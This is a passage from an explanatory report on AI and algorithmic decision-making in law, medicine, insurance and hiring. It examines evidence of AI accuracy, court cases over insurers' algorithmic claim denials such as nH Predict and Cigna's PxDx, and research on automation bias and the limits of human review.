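So far, few parties have been keen to consent. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, reports that many lawyers were reluctant to go first. By March 2026, four months after the launch, the system had not produced an award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). This makes the advertised savings hard to assess. The AAA claims that cases finish 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost at least 35 per cent less, but it was already quoting those figures in October 2025, before the launch, based on early testing. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* gives another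 AAA estimate, a fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, or 40 to 50 per cent.

The association expects to eventually extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes. Two building firms can negotiate how to settle a dispute, but a customer usually accepts whatever arbitration clause is in the company's standard terms. If agreement to the AI arbitrator were part of a phone contract, the customer would be in much the same position as the benefits claimant.

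### Where AI has beaten professionals

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that other researchers had already given to 61 American federal judges. The question was which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. The gap is large, and newer models are stronger. But the result comes from one invented case, and "correct" here means what the formal rules required. A judge who departed from them may have made a mistake or may have thought the rules led to an unfair result.

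In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel studied 70,000 job applicants, mostly for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with an AI voice system or a human recruiter. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 per cent more job offers, and 17 per cent more of them were still in the job after a month. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 per cent chose the AI, which is better evidence for Vos's prediction than the survey of arbitration professionals. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, however, so the study shows that the AI was better at drawing out useful information but does not test whether it would be better at choosing whom to hire.

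Medicine has the most studies, and *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites several of them. In one from 2025, Christiansen and colleagues tested AI models on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 20 hospitals in eight countries. The models correctly identified whether a tumour was cancerous in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 83 per cent for expert examiners and 78 per cent for less experienced ones. Microsoft reported that its system correctly diagnosed about 85 per cent of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20 per cent for experienced doctors. But the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or internet searches, all of which they would normally use in such cases.

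Zöller and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups of AI models beat 85 per cent of the doctors, but groups that combined doctors and AI models did better than either alone, because the doctors and the models made different mistakes. The best evidence from real patients also comes from doctors working with AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results were published in January 2026, more than 100,000 women had their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or, as is standard, by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms.

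AI on its own has outperformed professionals mostly on written cases and stored images. In the two large randomised studies of real people, a human still made the decision. This evidence supports using the systems and makes it hard to defend a professional who refuses to consult them, but it does not yet directly support removing the professional.

### When a doctor may ignore the system

Doctors are the first professionals to face this as a practical legal question. In England, under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must be logically defensible, so the whole profession can be at fault for ignoring a better method. Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that once machines were demonstrably better at diagnosis, the law would require doctors in some fields to use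 them.

Berz argues that statistical superiority does not settle what is reasonable. A system that beats the average doctor may not beat this one, and a good overall figure can hide poor results for patients with rare conditions or from ethnic minorities. Negligence law asks what a doctor could reasonably understand and act on at the time. Berz therefore thinks that English doctors have no general duty to follow AI at present, and that one could arise only if:

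- regulators have approved the system and it suits the patient
- a recognised body has endorsed it, such as NICE, which issues guidance on treatments for the National Health Service
- the doctor knows in advance what the system is for, what data it learned from and where it performs badly
- she can see, in clinical terms, why it made this particular recommendation.

Once those conditions hold, a doctor who ignores the system needs a stronger reason than general unease, such as evidence that it performs badly on patients like hers.

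A doctor can also be negligent for following the system. Berz imagines a doctor who relies on a detection tool that misses a brain tumour until it is too late to treat. If NICE recommended the tool and nothing else pointed to a tumour, she probably acted reasonably, even though the patient was seriously harmed. She would probably be negligent if she had used the tool on a kind of patient it was not designed for, or if the patient's symptoms were getting worse and she ordered no further tests. Berz adds that a doctor may have to investigate further simply because a life is at stake and the system gives no visible grounds for its answer.

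The most debatable condition is that the system must explain each recommendation. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it works, because trials have shown that it does. Berz accepts that doctors may rely on drug trials whose details they do not know, but argues that the approval of AI systems gives no comparable assurance. That criticism of the approval process is fair, but it will weaken as systems go through trials like the Swedish one. At some point, overriding a well-tested system because it cannot explain itself will seem as hard to justify as refusing to prescribe lithium because its mechanism is not fully understood.

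### If the machine is clearly more accurate

A common objection to letting machines decide is that accuracy on average is no reason to decide against a particular person, and this objection has some merit. Berz describes a breast cancer test that detects 90 per cent of cancers and wrongly flags 9 per cent of healthy women. If 1 per cent of women have the disease, among 10,000 women the test flags 90 who have cancer and 891 who do not, so a woman with a positive result has about a 9 per cent chance of having it. A doctor who mistakes the 90 per cent detection rate for that chance may badly mislead her. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes that anyone who applies such a rule should consider how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain its result is for her and how much harm a mistake would do.

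But Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* goes too far in claiming that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". The woman with the positive result has good reason to have a biopsy and little reason to write her will. Human experts generalise from past cases too. If a system is more accurate even for people with unusual circumstances, the reply is no reason to prefer a person, though it is still a good reason to let people submit facts that the system has not considered.

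The reply about shared errors is stronger. Suppose ten employers each have a manager who wrongly rejects 20 per cent of suitable candidates, and the managers' mistakes are unrelated. A suitable candidate who applies to all ten has about a one in 10 million chance (0.2¹⁰) of being rejected everywhere. Now suppose all ten buy the same system, which wrongly rejects only 10 per cent. Each employer makes half as many mistakes, but one suitable candidate in ten is rejected by all of them. In practice, managers share prejudices, so their mistakes are partly related and the real difference is smaller. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that employers can also make worse hires when they all adopt the same, more accurate algorithm. However, using several different systems would also solve the problem, so this is an argument for variety rather than for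 human decisions in particular.

Susienka's own argument rests on the duties that judges and doctors have to particular people because of their roles, not on accuracy. She argues that these duties include "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect we owe someone simply as a person. When a court sends someone to prison for life, a human being who understands what that means for him should make the decision and tell him. An official who merely passes on a system's output has not done this, even if the output is right. Susienka also fears that people who stop making such decisions will stop asking whether the law itself is just. (She lists Huq among the supporters of a right to a human decision, although he argued against one.) *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) likewise objects that pointing to human failings overlooks the emotional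 and moral side of deciding about people.

This reply holds however good the machine is, but other considerations can outweigh it. Suppose judges wrongly imprison 10 of every 1,000 defendants and a system would wrongly imprison 4. Giving all 1,000 a human judge would then send six more innocent people to prison, and those six are unlikely to feel respected. If the figures were 10 and 9, many defendants might reasonably prefer the judge. Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and would leave the public to work out which. Some of what she values may not require a human to decide. Coglianese, who favours automation, also worries that automated government would lack empathy, and wants agencies to make sure that people can still talk to a human who acknowledges their situation.

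All these comparisons assume that there is a right answer, as there is to whether a tumour is cancerous. Whether a student finance office should waive a debt and how long a burglar should spend in prison are matters of discretion, so there is no such answer for a system to predict. A system could predict what most judges would do, or apply a policy more consistently than they do, and consistency would have kept the Colombians' claims in Miami from depending on which judge heard them. But somebody would first have to choose between the approach of the judge who granted 5 per cent of claims and that of the judge who granted 88 per cent, and greater accuracy cannot settle that choice. Huq himself accepts that machines may be unable to match people at fundamental choices of value.

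## When a signature counts as a human decision

People holding any of the four views need some way to tell whether a person made a decision or only signed it. Those who would allow any tool need the distinction less, until they face a rule such as California's SB 947, under which it matters whether a human corroborated a dismissal. Even advocates of automation need it, because comparing doctors with a system is useless if the doctors were copying the system.

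The best-documented dispute involves American health insurers, which tell customers that doctors make certain decisions. Reporters and courts have obtained records of how those doctors work.

### A forecast of 16.6 days

In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. She had a Medicare Advantage plan, under which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage nursing home care. naviHealth's program, nH Predict, estimated she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days.

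Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT told Walter's story in a 2023 series, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes from that month show that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she could not dress, reach the toilet or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a medical director at naviHealth had cited the 16.6 days in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. More than a year later, after she had spent her life savings, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and held that she was owed for more than three weeks of treatment.

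nH Predict takes a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, finds similar people in a database of six million past patients, and estimates how long the patient will stay. That is useful for planning a return home. But the estimate is an average, so even if it is exactly right, many patients will need longer. The physician Ziad Obermeyer, who researches bias in algorithms, told STAT that past stays also reflect who had family support and who ran out of money. A program that learns from such stays will treat an early exit forced by poverty as a normal recovery.

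The medical director's note proves that the forecast was part of the reasoning, but not that nobody read Walter's file. A doctor might cite a forecast alongside her own findings. The note looks bad because the clinical evidence so clearly contradicted the forecast.

### Targets of 3 and then 1 per cent

UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020, after Walter's case. Former employees told STAT that the forecast then changed from a guide into a deadline. Internal documents show that in 2022 naviHealth expected its case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3 per cent of the days nH Predict projected. In 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1 per cent. Case managers, also called care coordinators, are mostly nurses and therapists who follow patients through their stay, run the program and decide whether to press for more care.

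The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together. Suppose she has ten patients and the program forecasts ten days for each, or 100 days in total. She meets the target if they use no more than 101. If one of them gets an infection and needs 20 days, the other nine have to leave after an average of nine days for her to meet it. So when one patient stays much longer than forecast, she has to either discharge others early or miss the target and hurt her own record.

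A naviHealth spokesperson said that the target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist whom the company fired in 2023, said that her supervisors held her to it. She said she had also missed paperwork deadlines. If a nurse objected that a patient was unsafe to leave, a training document told staff to say that the projection came from a comparison with similar patients and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the question was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

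Most of the employees spoke anonymously, and several thought the program itself was helpful. They complained that managers penalised them for disagreeing with it.

### UnitedHealth's answer: only doctors deny

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not deny anyone care. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators may approve care but may not refuse it. A coordinator who cannot establish that a stay is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians. The memorandum says that the physician reviews the patient's clinical information and applies Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. New medical directors get eight to twelve weeks of training.

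If that account is accurate, a doctor makes every denial, and the coordinators' targets matter less than they seem to. We can't tell from the staff numbers alone whether the doctors have time to decide properly, because that depends on how many cases each coordinator refers. There are about 16 coordinators for each medical director. If every coordinator referred two cases a day, each doctor would have about 33 cases and nearly 15 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. At five referrals a day, each doctor would have less than six minutes per case. STAT reported that a supervisor had told staff that one physician who kept overruling them "isn't necessarily reading" everything they wrote. A senior manager replied that the company trains its physicians to read all the documents in a case.

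The memorandum also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs care, although they remain responsible for the schedule. The program could therefore affect who loses care even if a doctor makes every decision on the evidence. Suppose a conscientious doctor never sees the forecast, but at each review has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a patient who still needs care. If an early forecast leads to four reviews instead of one, and the mistakes are independent, the patient's risk of a wrong refusal rises from 10 per cent to about 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴).

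Something like this happened to Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery. His wife won two appeals against naviHealth's denials and lost the third. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. naviHealth told STAT that it may issue repeated denials because an obstacle to discharge has gone or because it disagrees with the outside reviewer.

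### Where the Lokken case stands

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and lost his coverage after about 19 days of care. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth described the outputs of the nH Predict algorithm as recommendations but disciplined or fired employees who departed from them.

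Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of their seven claims in February 2025 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He held that the federal Medicare Act displaces state law on how insurers make coverage decisions, so the plaintiffs could not argue that using the program was unreasonable or in bad faith. But UnitedHealth's policy documents stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. Tunheim let the plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith, because a court could decide them by asking whether the company had kept that promise.

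The case therefore depends on whether the people named as decision-makers decided, which is almost exactly the question a believer in the strict view would ask. The plaintiffs can raise it only because UnitedHealth put the promise in writing. An insurer that removed the sentence from its documents might avoid a similar claim, though Medicare's regulator could still enforce its own rules. The regulator told STAT that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment, and that a clinician must first reassess the patient.

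*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 per cent in 2019 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, since naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealth in July 2019. But UnitedHealth changed its staff and procedures as well as its software, and doctors told to be stricter could have produced the same rise without the software.

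In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted much of what the plaintiffs wanted and set a deadline, as reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In September she let UnitedHealth amend its defence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The plaintiffs had opposed the change in Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), arguing that the company was more than a year late in raising the filed rate doctrine. That doctrine stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a regulator-approved price, so it could defeat the damages claim without anyone establishing who made the denials.

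Three years after the lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group began, no court has found that nH Predict made any denial. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, the company denies the main allegations about nH Predict and points out that no court has certified a class. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and scheduled the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because in September Elkins asked both sides to propose extensions.

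### Three thousand denials an hour

The insurer Cigna used a simpler system, called PxDx, which compares the code for a patient's test or treatment with the code for the diagnosis. If the pair is not on Cigna's list of acceptable matches, the system marks the claim for refusal and a doctor signs off the refusal. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described approving refusals in batches of 50.

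At that average, a doctor would make 3,000 decisions an hour, and all 300,000 refusals would take 100 hours. The doctors may have studied a few claims carefully and signed the rest in bulk, but they could not have studied many. If opening a patient's record and reading the relevant part takes at least a minute, a doctor could have done so for at most 60 of every 3,000 claims, or 2 per cent.

Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests, uses no AI, and runs after patients have already had the treatment. That timing makes the harm smaller than in Walter's case, though the patient may still receive a bill. Cigna could also argue that comparing two codes takes no medical judgment. If so, whoever wrote the list made the real decision, like the head office that set the income threshold for student grants, and the doctor's signature added nothing. That may be a defensible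 way to process routine claims, but then the company should not present the result as a doctor's judgment of the patient's needs.

In 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx, *Kisting-Leung v Cigna*, to proceed. The health plans left decisions about medical necessity to a medical director, and on the facts alleged, the judge did not accept that an algorithm's output could replace the director's decision. As in *Lokken*, the patients based their argument on the insurer's own wording.

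### California's SB 1120

California has written a similar promise into law. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision, and must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software also may not base its determination solely on group data, a rule that seems aimed at forecasts like the one for Walter.

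The statute is closer to the strict view than most laws on automated decisions, and it is better than requiring only a signature because it lists what the clinician must consider. A Cigna doctor who signed 50 refusals in ten seconds could not plausibly claim to have considered 50 medical histories. However, the statute sets no minimum time and does not say how an insurer must prove that the clinician considered anything. A doctor who opens the file, glances at the software's recommendation and accepts it has broken the rule, but her records might look much like those of a doctor who complied.

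It probably would not have helped Walter or Lokken even if they had lived in California. On Tunheim's reasoning, the Medicare Act overrides state rules about how Medicare Advantage insurers decide on coverage. Federal law also exempts many employers that pay for their workers' healthcare themselves from state insurance rules.

### A score that was already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with the problem differently in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that only the lenders made decisions.

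The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the applicant could ask only the lender for an explanation, and the lender does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

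The EU court took the opposite approach to the Canadian firearms case, which depended on the registry's legal effect. It looked at what usually happened after a low score, and treated the score as the decision even if a lender's employee signed the refusal.

The court did not define "strongly". A bank that refuses 97 per cent of applicants with low scores may be following the score, or its staff may have looked at each applicant's debts and reached the same conclusion. The ruling is more useful for making the scoring company answer questions than for determining whether a particular loan officer used her own judgment.

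### Uber's reviewers

Uber ended several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. It said members of a specialist team had investigated and made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the team members' role and disagreed on 4 April 2023, in one of several rulings that day on drivers' rights against Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola.

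The appeal judges held that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in the dismissals. Nothing indicated that anyone had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them, and Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had. The dismissals therefore counted as automated decisions, and Uber had to tell the drivers more about how it had made them.

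The result depended largely on who had to prove what. In the Canadian visa cases, it was enough for the government to provide evidence that an officer had made the decision, but the Dutch judges expected Uber to show what its employees had actually done.

### What an outsider can check

These cases suggest five things that someone can observe without reading the reviewer's mind.

| What to check | Sign that a person decided | How it can mislead |
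|---|---|---|
| Information seen | She opened the person's own records, including evidence against the system's output | Opening a file is not reading it |
| Time per case | She had long enough to read what mattered | Averages hide variation, and some cases are easy |
| Power to depart | She could reverse the output in either direction without anyone's permission | She may never use the power |
| Rate of departure | She reversed outputs about as often as they were wrong | A low rate may reflect an accurate system |
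| Penalties for departing | Her pay, targets and appraisal did not depend on agreeing | Managers can apply pressure without writing it down |

Checking what information a signer looked at, and for how long, can show that nobody made the decision more reliably than it can show that somebody did. If a doctor never opened a patient's record, she cannot have weighed it. If she had it open for ten minutes, she may still have spent that time on the telephone. For the American humanities grants, these checks would have been enough to show that neither official had made the decisions, because neither had read the applications.

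Whether a reviewer has real power to override a forecast depends partly on the penalties for using it. UnitedHealth says a coordinator has full authority to approve a longer stay. If the plaintiffs are right that she risked her job by using that authority, it meant little. A target for length of stay also discourages her from keeping patients longer than the forecast but not from sending them home sooner. A company would miss this difference if it counted all departures from the forecast together.

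As a sixth check, someone who holds the strict view might ask whether the reviewer recorded her own conclusion before she saw the system's. Few deployers work this way, since it saves little time, but such a record would be the clearest evidence that the judgment was hers.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

A low override rate can mean that the system is rarely wrong or that reviewers miss its errors, so the rate alone doesn't show whether review is working, though critics of automated decisions often point out how low it is. Suppose reviewers overrule the system in 20 of 1,000 cases, a rate of 2 per cent. If the system was wrong in exactly those 20, the reviewers did their job perfectly, and a higher rate would have meant more mistakes. If it was wrong in 200, they missed at least 180.

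A higher reversal rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful either. A manager who wants to impress a regulator could tell reviewers to reverse 2 per cent of outputs, and the reviewers could pick the cases at random. If 20 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, random reversals would correct fewer than one of them on average (20 × 2 per cent = 0.4) and overturn about 20 correct ones. To tell these reviewers from careful ones, somebody has to find out which outputs were wrong, for instance by having independent experts reassess a random sample without seeing the system's answers.

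The share of appeals that succeed does not show how many refusals were wrong overall. The *Lokken* plaintiffs allege that more than 90 per cent of the denials patients appeal are reversed, and they call this a 90 per cent error rate. UnitedHealth disputes the allegation. Even if the figure is right, it covers only people who appealed. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 50 patients appeal and 45 win. The success rate on appeal is 90 per cent, but mistakes have been established in only 4.5 per cent of the refusals. The true share could be anywhere from 4.5 to 99.5 per cent because nobody has reviewed the other 950, though such a high success rate is a good reason to do so.

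naviHealth told STAT in December 2023 that it did not know its own denial rates. A company in that position cannot say how often its doctors disagree with the forecast, let alone whether they disagree in the right cases.

### The records that would settle it

Elkins's ruling on document disclosure, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), is a useful guide to what an investigator should request. UnitedHealth must produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. It must also hand over training materials, projected savings, the files of its internal AI Review Board, and records of how it assessed, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care. Many of these go back to 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare practice before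 and after the program was introduced. Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that the company must also identify staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class.

She did not order the company to produce the source code or the data and rules behind the program, which seems right for this question. The code might show why nH Predict gave Walter 16.6 days, but not whether the medical director would have listened to a nurse who said that Walter could not dress herself.

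For an individual decision, the most useful records are:

- the system's output, and the time at which the reviewer first saw it
- a log of which documents she opened and for how long
- her reasons, in her own words, including why she rejected any evidence on the other side
- the number of cases she had that day
- any target, warning or bonus linked to her agreement with the system.

A single file may still be ambiguous, but a large set of files allows a better test. An investigator can start with patients to whom nH Predict gave the same number of days, and compare those who could walk and dress by the end of that period with those who could not. If doctors were deciding, they should have ended payment far more often for the patients who had recovered. If both groups lost coverage at about the same rate, the doctors were not responding to the patients' condition, whatever they signed. The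 investigator can then compare patients in similar condition who received different forecasts. If those with shorter forecasts lost coverage sooner, the program was influencing the outcome, either because doctors deferred to it or because it brought those cases up for review earlier. The investigator could tell which from the review dates.

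## Whether people can supervise systems they do not understand

Supervised delegation depends on the reviewer noticing mistakes in the system's output. A log showing that she opened the file and spent ten minutes on it does not establish that she would have noticed one. If reviewers accept almost anything a system proposes, or overrule it mainly when it is right, a deployer can obey every law on human review without protecting the people affected.

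### Why people defer to machines

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before benefits offices had AI systems. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and traced automation bias to how people divide their attention. People doing several tasks at once pay less attention to a machine that usually works. They found the bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes the resulting errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the machine did not flag.

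People trust a machine more as it builds a good record. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows this. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the share fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

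How well people supervise an AI system also depends on the time and effort it takes to correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work. A deployer could produce the same effect by accident if its software lets staff accept an output with one click but makes them write a paragraph to reject it.

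Disagreeing with the system can also be risky for the reviewer. naviHealth's case managers had targets tied to the forecast. Even without a target, a social worker may expect more blame for harm to a child if she overrode the risk score than if she followed it.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and let them consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the rest.

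All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Article 14 of the AI Act relies partly on awareness of automation bias, but this result suggests that awareness is not enough. The averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong answer, since only about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and half of the affected group's cases came with sound advice. But no group worked without AI, so the trial does not show that the doctors would have done better alone.

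*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent unaided to 82.6 per cent with a language model that cited its sources. The citations made the model more persuasive whether or not it was right. When a cited source appeared to support the advice, the doctors' rate of adopting correct recommendations rose from 34 to 77 per cent, but their rate of resisting incorrect ones fell from 92 to 35 per cent.

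Doctors may be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with the notes of doctors who did not, and found them nearly indistinguishable. So the doctors were probably not copying the assessment. However, the result would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot, and it is little evidence of whether they would have caught its mistakes.

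### Caseworkers, health workers and judges

Fewer experiments have studied people who work in public services. The most encouraging is a randomised trial by Nava, which built a chatbot for staff who help people claim benefits. In the trial, 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical client questions. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved their accuracy by 40 per cent on average, and most on the hardest questions. This is a good reason to give caseworkers the tool, but it does not show how often they would reject a wrong answer.

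*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) measured how often community health workers in India followed a chatbot's correct and incorrect answers. In clear-cut scenarios, they followed 84.7 per cent of the correct answers and 58.7 per cent of the incorrect ones. They could tell the difference to some extent, but they still accepted most of the mistakes and rejected some good advice.

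Judges' deference to risk tools may wear off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Stevenson finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. The overview also describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to assess defendants before trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

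### Recruiters and lenders

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to shortlist three of five candidates for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Two candidates were white men, two were men from one other racial group with equally good CVs, and the fifth was unqualified. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured neither group, participants chose both groups equally. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants followed its recommendations in up to 90 per cent of cases. Those with experience of hiring did no better. Wilson told the University of Washington (2025) that people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases unless the bias was obvious.

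The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the system, and no single shortlist was wrong. A reviewer who checked each shortlist for mistakes could have approved them all, because the discrimination appears only when the choices are counted together.

European Commission researchers Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found a less clear pattern among professionals in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicants performed well or repaid more. Some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told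 them which kind they had.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the biased one. On their own they had slightly favoured women. The fair system removed that preference, and the biased one led them to discriminate against women. Even when the system clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, even though most would have earned more by always following it. They often rejected the system's advice, but its bias still affected their decisions. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination, although the AI Act relies on it for that purpose.

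Oversight helped at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters see a list of candidates recommended by an AI system, which they can look through or skip before searching the database themselves. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 real vacancies and found that recruiters working alone produced lists that were fairer by gender than the system's. Recruiters who looked at the system's list and then searched for more candidates produced the fairest lists.

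The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on how hard the vacancy was to fill, so differences between jobs may explain part of the result. They also could not see candidates' names, photographs or gender. But unlike most reviewers, they had to find candidates of their own instead of only approving or rejecting the system's, and this difference probably matters.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

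Reviewers miss errors and also change correct results to wrong ones, as in Huq's example of the school grades. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. If reviewers catch 30 per cent of the errors, 350 remain. If they also wrongly reverse 2 per cent of the 9,500 correct outputs, they add 190 errors. The review has then raised the total from 500 to 540, making the deployer's decisions slightly worse.

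To break even, the reviewers would have to catch 190 of the 500 errors, or 38 per cent. More generally, if *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly reverse, review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

The Indian health workers caught 41.3 per cent of the wrong answers and rejected 15.3 per cent of the right ones. At those rates, review would help only if the chatbot were wrong more than 27 per cent of the time. They would presumably reject less advice from a chatbot they knew to be reliable, but then they would probably also catch fewer of its errors.

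The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for reviewers to improve on it. If only 100 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers still reverse 2 per cent of the correct ones, they create 198 errors. Even if they caught all 100 mistakes, the deployer would have 98 more errors than without review.

A deployer can improve the result by choosing what to review. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs are refusals, and 400 of the 500 errors are among them. If reviewers look only at refusals, and correct and create errors at the same rates as before, they correct 120 errors and create 32. The total number of errors falls from 500 to 412, with a fifth of the work.

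The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they often are not. If the 190 new errors give housing to people who did not quite qualify, and the 150 corrections keep vulnerable people off the street, a council might reasonably think the review is worthwhile.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green (2021), who had run the experiment on risk scores with Chen, surveyed about 40 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argued that these policies rest on the untested assumption that people can do the oversight required of them. He thinks the evidence suggests they cannot.

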